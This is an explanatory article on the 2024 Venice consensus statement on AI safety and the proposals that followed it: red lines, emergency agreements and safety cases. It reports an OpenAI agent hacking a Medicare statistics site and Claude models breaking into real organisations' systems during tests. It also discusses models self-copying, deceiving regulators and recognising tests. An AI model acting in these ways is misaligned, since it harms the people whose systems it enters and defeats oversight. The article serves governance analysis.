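# Andrew Yao and the 2024 Venice Consensus on AI Safety as a Global Public Good

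## What was the Venice dialogue, and who signed its statement?

In September 2024 a group of AI scientists and policy experts from China, North America, Europe and Singapore met in Venice and signed the "Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good". They published the non-binding statement, which is a few pages long, on 16 September. The signatories ask governments to prepare together for AI systems that could cause catastrophes, through emergency agreements between states, proof of safety from developers, and research into ways of checking that proof.

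Four computer scientists convened the Venice meeting. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award (the highest honour in computing), heads the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS) and the College of AI at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yoshua Bengio, who also holds the Turing Award, teaches at the Université de Montréal and founded the AI institute Mila. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the standard textbook on AI. Ya-Qin Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu and the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series the same four had started a year earlier. The series has continued since, most recently in London, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*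 (2026).

The dialogues are about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A model that was at the frontier in September 2024 is now far behind it. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) point out in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI usually have frontier systems in mind.

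Diplomats would call the Venice meeting a Track II dialogue. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, define Track II diplomacy as informal, unofficial contact between private citizens, as distinct from "track 1.5", which is also unofficial but includes some government officials. Track II participants may know ministers well, but they take part in a personal capacity. The best-known precedent is the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957. Nathan Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, credits them with influencing several arms control treaties.

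American and Chinese officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. But Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who took no part in the dialogue, told Meaghan Tobin of *The New York Times* that each country feared the other would race ahead if it slowed down for safety. Scientists who speak only for themselves can agree more easily than officials can.

### From Ditchley Park to Beijing

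The first dialogue took place from 18 to 20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. FAR.AI, an American non-profit research group, organised it with Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and the Ditchley Foundation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (FAR.AI Staff, 2023). Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, reports that more than 20 scientists and governance experts attended. Some of them signed a joint statement, and CHAI's press release, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), lists 19 names.

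CHAI published the release on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and people have since confused the first dialogue with the summit. Gardels, for example, wrongly places the dialogue at Bletchley Park. The scientists met at Ditchley, and their meeting ended well before the summit opened.

The Ditchley statement asked for mandatory registration of models above a certain capability level and for independent audits of their developers. It also asked for "clear red lines", but the signatories did not specify what these should be. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy.

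They filled the gap in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, at the Aman Summer Palace hotel. The partner this time was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute with state backing. Geoffrey Hinton, the third Turing Award winner in the group, now joined Yao and Bengio. A red line, in the sense the participants gave it, is a behaviour or capability that an AI system must never have. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five and calls the list non-exhaustive:

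- No system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. This covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
- No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
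- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The red lines are harder to apply than they look. Before a model is released, testers could in principle check for the abilities forbidden by the lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception, but the line on power-seeking forbids conduct, which may appear only later. The statement also sets no numerical thresholds for words like "unduly", "substantially" and "serious". The signatories knew this, since in the same statement they asked for methods to "operationalize" the red lines before any system is likely to cross them. They put the burden on developers to show convincingly that their systems will stay within the lines.

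On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The release is the organisers' own account and does not name the officials.

### Three days at the Casa dei Tre Oci

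The Venice dialogue focused on enforcement mechanisms for the Beijing red lines, according to FAR.AI's press release on the meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The Beijing meeting had left enforcement unresolved.

The Safe AI Forum hosted the event with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank founded by the billionaire Nicolas Berggruen. The participants met in the Casa dei Tre Oci, a building in Venice that Berggruen owns. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk had founded the Forum to run the dialogues. The Forum was still a project of FAR.AI and became independent later in 2024. IDAIS states that the Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs.

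The programme lasted three days. On the first day the scientists discussed the risks and ways to counter them, including early-warning thresholds (levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line), AI safety institutes, verification and international governance. The statement came out of these discussions. Policymakers and other experts joined on the second day and the scientists presented the statement to them, so the group can't have had much more than a day to settle the wording. It is unclear whether the organisers arrived with a draft.

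The version of the statement that Gardels printed in *Noema*, the Berggruen Institute's magazine, differs from the official text in several places and looks like an earlier draft. In that version, funds for independent safety research should eventually reach a third of spending on AI research and development. The signatories at Ditchley and Beijing had both asked for a third of such spending to go to safety. The official Venice text has "a significant fraction" instead, so the group apparently dropped the figure during drafting.

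The guests on the second day included Mary Robinson, the former President of Ireland; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European standards committee for AI. FAR.AI's release refers to "former heads of state" in the plural, but Robinson is the only one on the list of signatories. All three guests signed, though the organisers' accounts suggest that they joined only once the text was ready and so endorsed a document that others had written.

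Some of the best-known participants joined remotely. Tobin reported that Hinton did, and Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) says the same of three leading Chinese policy figures: Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Xue Lan, who directs Tsinghua's institute for AI governance; and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

The meeting almost certainly ran from 5 to 8 September, the dates given by IDAIS, Tobin, Tsinghua AIR and FAR.AI's events page, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. FAR.AI's press release gives 6–8 September instead. The programme lasted three days, so the 5th may have been a day for arrivals. Tobin's report appeared on the Monday when the group published its statement, and Hadfield (2024) dates that report to 16 September in *AI Pioneers Call for Protections Against ‘Catastrophic Risks’*, a notice on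 her website.

### The signatories

IDAIS lists 33 people as signatories of the Venice statement. The table groups them by where they worked, which is not always where they come from. IDAIS gives no affiliation for Dan Baer or Benjamin Prud'homme; the table counts Baer under the United States and Prud'homme under Canada.

| Place of work | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| China | 12 | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Tang Jie, He Tianxing (all Tsinghua University); Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences); Zhang HongJiang, Wang Zhongyuan (BAAI); Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao (Shanghai AI Laboratory); Yang Yaodong (Peking University) |
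| United States | 12 | Stuart Russell, Dawn Song (Berkeley); Gillian Hadfield (Johns Hopkins); Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (Carnegie Endowment); Dan Baer; Sam Bowman (Anthropic); Dawn Nakagawa (Berggruen Institute); Adam Gleave (FAR.AI); Fynn Heide, Conor McGurk, Isabella Duan, Saad Siddiqui (Safe AI Forum) |
| Europe | 4 | Mary Robinson (Trinity College Dublin); Robert Trager (Oxford); Sebastian Hallensleben (VDE, a German engineering association); Chen Xin (ETH Zurich) |
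| Canada | 3 | Yoshua Bengio (Montréal); Geoffrey Hinton (Toronto); Benjamin Prud'homme |
| Singapore | 2 | Kwok-Yan Lam (Singapore's AI safety institute); Ong Chen Hui (Infocomm and Media Development Authority) |

China and the United States each had twelve signatories, but six of the Americans by this count worked for the organisers or the host. Without those six, China had twice as many signatories as the United States. Half of the Chinese twelve had posts at Tsinghua. The list is a narrow base for a statement about a global public good, since nobody on it worked in Africa, Latin America or India.

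The presence of Singaporeans, Canadians and Europeans fits advice that Heide helped write before he ran the Forum. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) recommended inviting people from third countries even when the main aim is to get Americans and Chinese talking, because it makes the event look less like a contest between rivals. They also suggested publishing a readout afterwards. Each side could then see that experts on the other side were worried too, and would have less reason to assume that it would be alone in being cautious.

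Nineteen of the 33 signatories had also signed the Ditchley statement, the Beijing statement or both. The newcomers were mostly policy people such as Robinson, Cuéllar and Ong, which suits a meeting about enforcement. Fewer people from companies signed than before. The Beijing signatories had included the chief executives of the Chinese AI companies Zhipu AI and RealAI and the head of research at ByteDance, but none of these three signed in Venice. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, who is also a Tsinghua professor, did sign. So did Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic and the first signatory in the series from a Western developer of frontier models. Under Track II conventions, neither man's signature commits his employer. No one from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta signed.

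The Chinese signatories had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and has chaired an advisory body of the science ministry. Zeng Yi sits on a national committee for AI governance. Guest and colleagues called BAAI, which had two signatories, a "quasi-government organization" and noted that the central government and the city of Beijing fund it and that it develops frontier models itself. They expected this imbalance in any such dialogue (the Soviet scientists at Pugwash were also closer to their state than the Americans were) and warned that it may limit what Chinese participants can say. The same ties also make their signatures more informative, because people in such posts would probably not sign a text to which Beijing strongly objected, though this does not mean that Beijing agreed with it.

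The list includes no serving official of the American or Chinese government. Singapore was the exception to the meeting's unofficial character, because Ong was an assistant chief executive of a government agency and Lam ran the national AI safety institute. By Guest and Williams's definition, their presence moves the dialogue somewhat closer to track 1.5.

The figure of 33 is slightly uncertain. Another version of the list has 31 names and leaves out Ya-Qin Zhang and Dawn Song. Zhang's absence is hard to believe, since he convened the meeting and his own institute describes him as joining the call. There is no such independent evidence for Song. IDAIS's list also contains an error, since it marks McGurk as a signatory of the Ditchley statement but CHAI's release from the time does not include him.

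AGORA, an online database of AI laws and policies, has a copy of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) and marks it as "enacted" on 8 September 2024. The label could mislead, because no state has adopted the statement. The database's editors attribute the enactment to "a multinational initiative or organization", which here means the dialogue itself.

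## Why call AI safety a global public good, and what would emergency agreements do?

The term "public good" comes from economics, where it has a stricter meaning than in everyday speech. In the textbook definition, one person's use of a public good leaves no less for others, and nobody can shut others out of it. Paul Samuelson set out the theory in 1954, using the term "collective consumption goods", as Pickhardt recounts in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"* (2009). The economist Scott Barrett applied the idea to states in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) and in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). In one of his examples, a few households turn off their floodlights during a meteor shower, and the whole street gets a better view, including the people who left their lights on.

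It is hard to get any state to pay for a global public good. Suppose a reliable method for detecting deception in AI models would cost 10 units to develop and be worth 3 to each of ten states. The total benefit would be 30, for a net gain of 20. But a state that paid alone would lose 7, while a state that waited for someone else to pay would get its 3 for nothing, so they all wait. If the ten split the bill, each would pay 1 and come out 2 ahead. Four states would be enough to fund it, since the method is worth 12 to them together. Each of the four would pay 2.5 and come out 0.5 ahead, but the six that stayed out would each gain the full 3, so every state would rather be one of the six.

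Inside a country, the government solves this problem with taxes. No world government exists to tax states, so they have to want to keep any arrangement they make. Barrett is still fairly optimistic about cases like the one above, where the good is a single thing that states either buy or don't. European governments jointly pay for the particle physics laboratory CERN, which probably no single country would have built alone. Sometimes one party values the result at more than its full cost and pays for it alone. The March of Dimes, an American charity, funded research on both polio vaccines, which the whole world now uses. Some AI safety research is probably like this already, because a company loses customers when its models misbehave.

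Preparedness works differently, because everyone's protection can depend on the least prepared state. Suppose the same ten states face an AI system that has escaped its developer's control and can spread through computer networks. If nine of them prepare to a level of 9 out of 10 and the tenth only to 2, the system can establish itself in the tenth state and attack the others from there. In the pure version of the case, everyone's protection is then 2. Economists call this a weakest-link good. Barrett's examples are eradicating a disease, containing drug resistance and defending against bioterrorism. The nine would gain more safety by spending money on the tenth state than on themselves. In the smallpox campaign, outside donors gave about $100 million to help poor countries eliminate the disease, and eradication has saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. The campaign still nearly failed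 for lack of money.

AI safety contains both kinds of problem. A published testing method is like the polio vaccine, since one good team can supply it to everyone. Emergency plans and protection against model theft are closer to weakest-link goods. Other parts are hardly public goods, because a developer can keep a safety technique secret and a group of states can refuse outsiders access to its testing laboratories. Some techniques also make AI more capable. A model that follows instructions reliably is safer and also sells better, so a state that shares the method helps its rivals compete.

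In *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) points out that pure public goods are rare and warns against stretching the concept. Barrett had counted the protection of human rights as a global public good. Anomaly objects that the concept is useful because it picks out results that everyone can recognise as beneficial, whatever their moral views. Keeping advanced AI under human control meets that standard fairly easily, but rules on what a chatbot may say about politics, which some governments also treat as AI safety, do not.

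The Venice signatories make none of these distinctions. They argue only that the risks are global, which makes it "necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good". Because the risks are global, people everywhere would gain from prevention. But that doesn't settle who should pay, or whether one careless state could undo the work of the rest, and the right kind of agreement depends on both. The emergency proposal suits the weakest-link case best, because it would have every state meet the same minimum.

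### The emergency proposal, step by step

The signatories propose that each state first set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks within its borders. These authorities would then work together on a global contingency plan. They would need an international body to convene them, help them develop and audit their regulations, and ensure that every state adopts a minimum set of measures.

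Model registration and disclosure come first among these measures. An authority would presumably learn from registration which advanced models exist and who is responsible for them, and from disclosure something about what they can do. The IDAIS text sets no threshold for registration and doesn't list what developers must disclose.

The history of disease control suggests why incident reporting matters. When SARS broke out in China, the authorities kept it secret, and within weeks the virus had spread around the world. Barrett notes that China had no legal duty to report it. The International Health Regulations of the time covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever, and SARS was new. A treaty with a fixed list of reportable AI incidents could fail in the same way, since the worst incident may be one that nobody thought to list.

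Tripwires are conditions agreed in advance that trigger a response. The signatories use the word without defining it. Suppose the authorities agreed that a model crosses a tripwire whenever it copies itself to an outside server during a test. Someone, perhaps the developer, the national authority or the international body, would still have to decide whether this had happened. Someone would also have to choose the response, such as a call to other governments, a pause in training or a shutdown. At Ditchley, the scientists had been more definite and wanted an immediate shutdown after a breach of a red line. The Venice text has no equivalent. It is just as open about contingency plans, which "experts and safety authorities" are to draw up and keep current.

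It is also unclear whether the body would sit within the United Nations. A UN body could reach every state, which matters if everyone's protection depends on the least prepared one. A small group would agree more easily. Barrett argues that two countries can often hold each other to an agreement, because each can credibly threaten to stop complying if the other does. The threat weakens with many members, since carrying it out hurts everyone still cooperating. The most capable models come from the United States and China, so a core agreement on how to build them could include only a few countries, even though nearly every state would have to be prepared for emergencies.

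The signatories suggest that the body could eventually enforce its standards by "conditioning access to markets on compliance". The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Its members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 they also compensated developing countries for the cost of joining. The treaty has been very successful. But Anomaly adds that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change did much worse partly because fossil fuels, unlike the chemicals banned under the Montreal Protocol, had no cheap substitutes.

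AI may be closer to the harder case. A penalty works only if it hurts the offender and other countries are willing to impose it, but a country that shuts out a leading model deprives its own companies of a useful product. A ban also does little against models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone can download and run them. Governments might also pass off protectionism as safety policy. Restricting market access would probably work better against a company that needs foreign customers than against the United States or China.

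The signatories treat the emergency agreements as a start. In the longer term, they want states to agree on a regime that keeps anyone from developing models capable of causing a global catastrophe. This asks much more of states because they would have to stop some models from being built, whereas the emergency agreements would let a company keep building more powerful models as long as it registered them and reported incidents. A government could easily accept the agreements and reject the regime, and the signatories say very little about how the regime would work.

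### An illustration: the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by the Australian government. The case serves here only as an illustration, because the direct harm was small and far less than the catastrophes that the scientists discussed in Venice. It is unusually well documented because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on them.

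Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it hacked into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email was sent.

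83 days passed between the breach and the email. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done, and for at least 29 it knew but had not told Australia.

A duty to report would have helped only with the 29 days between 12 August and the email. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and under New York's RAISE Act they will have 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers (November 2026) in "New York RAISE Act". Counting from 12 August, the Californian deadline would have fallen on 27 August, 14 days before the email, and the New York one on 15 August, 26 days before it. But both laws have companies report to American state authorities, which would then have had to inform the Australian government, and a breach with such minor effects probably would not count as "critical"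 under either law.

Registration would have covered this agent only if it applied to models that a company uses internally. Unauthorised entry into a government system is an obvious candidate for a tripwire, but a tripwire is useful only if someone is monitoring it. The nine days lost in Canberra would have been the easiest to save, since a contact point agreed in advance, with someone on duty, would have prevented most of that delay.

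The developer in this case was American and the victim Australian, which also exposes a gap in any scheme that starts with domestic authorities. Eileen Donahoe asked how countries that don't control where frontier AI comes from can still have a say in its governance, at a session on safety coordination summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. The Venice answer would be the international body, which could pass warnings between authorities.

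In November 2026 Australia's government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator, with the power to penalise companies that fail to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the AI Safety Institute would carry out those checks. The regulator is close to what the signatories meant by a domestic authority, but ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes the plan as a response to the breach.

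### What governments had built by late 2026

No international body of the kind proposed in Venice exists. The closest is a network of AI safety institutes, which Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods of testing models, but the network has no power to require registration or respond to an emergency.

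In Seoul in May 2024, before the Venice meeting, governments announced that they intended to build a network. The meeting therefore did not cause the launch, which came two months after it. The Venice signatories credit earlier government summits with creating the institutes.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments had promised both in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted six days after the Venice statement came out. They had been negotiating that text for months, so here too the timing alone doesn't show that the statement had any influence.

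The first Global Dialogue was scheduled for July 2026. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned against "two days of scripted national statements", and its proposals included a global framework for evaluating frontier AI. By August, Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) judged in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the UN forum was advancing but that China wanted to build alternative institutions. If that happens, states will have to choose which of the rival institutions should host any emergency body.

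The closest match to the emergency proposal is in the talks between Washington and Beijing. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September, after meeting the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). As of the next day, Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). A week later, a Chinese spokesperson confirmed only that China was willing to keep talking (Beijing Review, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental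 dialogue*).

By 10 November Bessent was more confident, saying in a New York speech that the two countries planned to establish the channel and that their talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in control, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The next round of talks was due that month, but neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The scientists in Venice had left much the same questions open two years earlier. There is no evidence that either government took the idea from them, and hotlines between rival powers are far older than IDAIS.

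### Can rivals keep safety apart from competition?

The signatories want governments to treat AI safety as an area where their scientists and engineers cooperate, separate from the competition over capabilities. The obvious objection is that, as Matt Sheehan said of the Venice meeting, each country fears that if it slows down for safety, the other will race ahead. In terms of the numerical example, each state worries that it will pay for safety while its rival spends the same money on getting ahead.

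A deeper difficulty is that the American and Chinese governments don't agree on what the dangers of AI are. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output. Washington treats this as a security matter, and Beijing calls the charge groundless. Four days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay in which he called for a slowdown on safety grounds and also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger". Beijing says that it takes safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. If one side counts the other's success as a safety risk, the two can't agree on which issues are about safety and which are about rivalry.

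Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the two sides don't need to trust each other before setting up an alert system. They only need to acknowledge that they share certain vulnerabilities. Contact points, a common way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures would help each side find out what had happened before it assumed the worst. This reply to the objection from distrust seems right for an alert system, because Sheehan's worry is about slowing down, and a country can send a warning without doing that.

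The same reasoning suggests which other topics rivals could share. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, who spent seven years in an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI, discuss AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons as concerns the two countries have in common. Neither country gains if a terrorist group uses a model to design a pathogen. Detailed tests of whether a model can help with such attacks are harder to share, because they can reveal what a government knows about the weapons. Techniques that make a model more controllable are probably the hardest to share, because they also make it more useful.

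The talks are only partly separate from the rivalry. Officials kept export controls on chips out of the September discussion, which removed one major source of conflict. But the AI exchanges took place during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), so AI safety could easily become leverage in trade negotiations. Former American officials have defended the talks by arguing that they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. That argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to disclose less.

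An alert system might also go unused in a crisis. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thinks both countries could easily set up the system but doubts that they will use it effectively. He also points out that the private sector has no part in it. That may be the more serious weakness, because governments can warn each other only about incidents they know of. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew about the breach at least four weeks before it told the Australian government.

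## How would developers and states show that an AI system is safe?

An alert system is useful only after something has gone wrong. The Venice signatories also wanted developers to show in advance that their models would stay within the Beijing red lines, through a procedure they called a Safety Assurance Framework.

### One model's path through the framework

Suppose a company is training a model that may soon be able to copy itself. The company tests it on ten tasks that together make up self-copying, such as renting a server, moving the weights there and starting the copy. The authorities have set an early-warning threshold at five of the ten tasks. (These numbers are illustrative, since the signatories give none.) The company needs to do only limited testing if the model completes two tasks, but stricter rules apply if it completes seven, even though the model has not crossed the red line.

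Above the threshold, the company writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. The company might argue that the model has no internet access and that a separate program blocks any attempt to move the weights. Independent auditors check both claims, with access to the company's staff, systems and records. A panel of experts may also have to approve the safety case before the company trains the model further or releases it.

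The signatories wanted models to be monitored after release as well as tested before it, because it is hard to predict how models will interact with users and other AI systems. They also wanted automatic checks that the assumptions of the safety case still hold. If someone ran a model outside the approved setting, for instance with an open internet connection, the checks would shut the model down safely.

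An assumption of this kind has already failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real companies or organisations during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models online. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but it missed the fourth, which dated from January, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. An automatic check for a live connection would probably have stopped all four at the start.

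The IDAIS text uses weaker wording for measures that come closer to stopping a model. Developers "must" demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines. They "should" submit a safety case, and states "should" mandate regular testing and independent audits. But states only "could" require experts to approve the safety case, which is the one step that would let an outsider reject it.

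The signatories are also inconsistent about when a safety case is needed. In their summary of the framework, they ask for one before a model is deployed, but the detailed version also covers development and further training. The difference matters because companies use their best models internally before releasing them, as OpenAI was doing in the Medicare case. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, now thinks periodically assessing a whole company is more promising than assessing one model at its public release.

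### A proof that nobody can yet write

The signatories concede that "we have not yet developed the necessary science to control" advanced AI. Yet they ask developers for "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that a system's design is safe, and they call this common practice in other safety-critical fields.

Setting a numerical limit on risk is common practice in aviation, where a catastrophic failure should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer tests a plane for that long, so engineers calculate its failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. For example, if two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. A neural network has no parts with known failure rates, so its developer has to rely much more on testing the whole system.

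Showing that an AI system is safe takes many tests when failures are rare. To be 95% sure that a model misbehaves in fewer than one task in a million, a developer would need about three million tests in a row without a failure. Even then, a model that did a billion tasks a day could misbehave nearly a thousand times daily. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in real use. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

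If governments took the "must" literally, the framework would probably halt every model above the threshold until researchers learned how to demonstrate safety. This is an inference, since the signatories do not call for a moratorium. A state could also avoid one by never requiring expert approval. But Russell, one of the conveners, had accepted the consequence a year earlier. He said in CHAI's release on the Ditchley meeting that when developers can't demonstrate safety, "they cannot build or deploy their systems."

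In the version of the statement that Gardels printed in *Noema*, a safety case should instead show that the design "achieves a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable manner". This specifies what the developer has to show, but not how low the probability must be. The official text leaves the judgment to scientists, which is awkward because they disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. The *Noema* version also reads "we must move to" stricter assurance above the thresholds, while the official English describes such assurance only as "needed". The official Chinese translation published by Tsinghua AIR keeps the "must", so the translators may have worked partly from an earlier draft.

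Thresholds are also hard to apply when tests cannot measure the full extent of a model's abilities. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities without more hard tasks. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

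### What outside reviewers find now

The nearest thing to the Venice safety case is a report from October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Sam Bowman, the first author, had signed the consensus statement in Venice. Anthropic published the report with a review by METR.

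Anthropic's August 2026 report has much of the structure of a safety case. It breaks the argument about misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) into eight main claims and supports each in turn. But it states most of its conclusions in words, where an engineer certifying an aircraft would have to give numbers. For example, it calls strong hidden capabilities "unlikely" and harm from known misalignment "low".

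METR reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They put less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, based on examples withheld from the public version.

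So the reviewers accepted the conclusion but not much of the argument for it. This is a problem for the framework because a developer can argue that its model is too weak to do serious harm only while that is true, and an early-warning threshold marks roughly where it stops being true.

The review was fairly light, and METR based it only on Anthropic's internal report. A second review in November drew on much more private information and concerned the risk that AI would automate AI research. In that review, published as *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the risk was low but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In the Venice scheme, that is the line between limited testing and a full safety case. If outsiders with extensive access to the company can't tell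 whether a model has crossed that line, a government office probably can't either.

Outside review can still change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. At the time, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Akinai (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, a Japanese news report, that six METR staff now have nearly the same access as the company's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. It can still remove confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that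 the details could help other AI developers.

The pseudonymous blogger Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges points out that METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, that METR shares a building with some of them, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. METR discloses the ties and the shared building. Stricter rules on conflicts of interest would help with both, but only a law can guarantee access.

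Illinois has gone furthest in that direction. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report incidents and publish safety frameworks, but a safety framework is well short of a safety case. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer. Signatories agree to justify in writing why each model's risks are acceptable and to state when that justification would no longer hold. But signing is voluntary, and the code doesn't require a proof that would convince the scientific community.

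The Venice signatories wanted to build on companies' own commitments, such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. The AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin complains that the third version of this policy drops the promise to slow down or stop if the company cannot give enough assurance about the risks. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

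### Checking claims without seeing secrets

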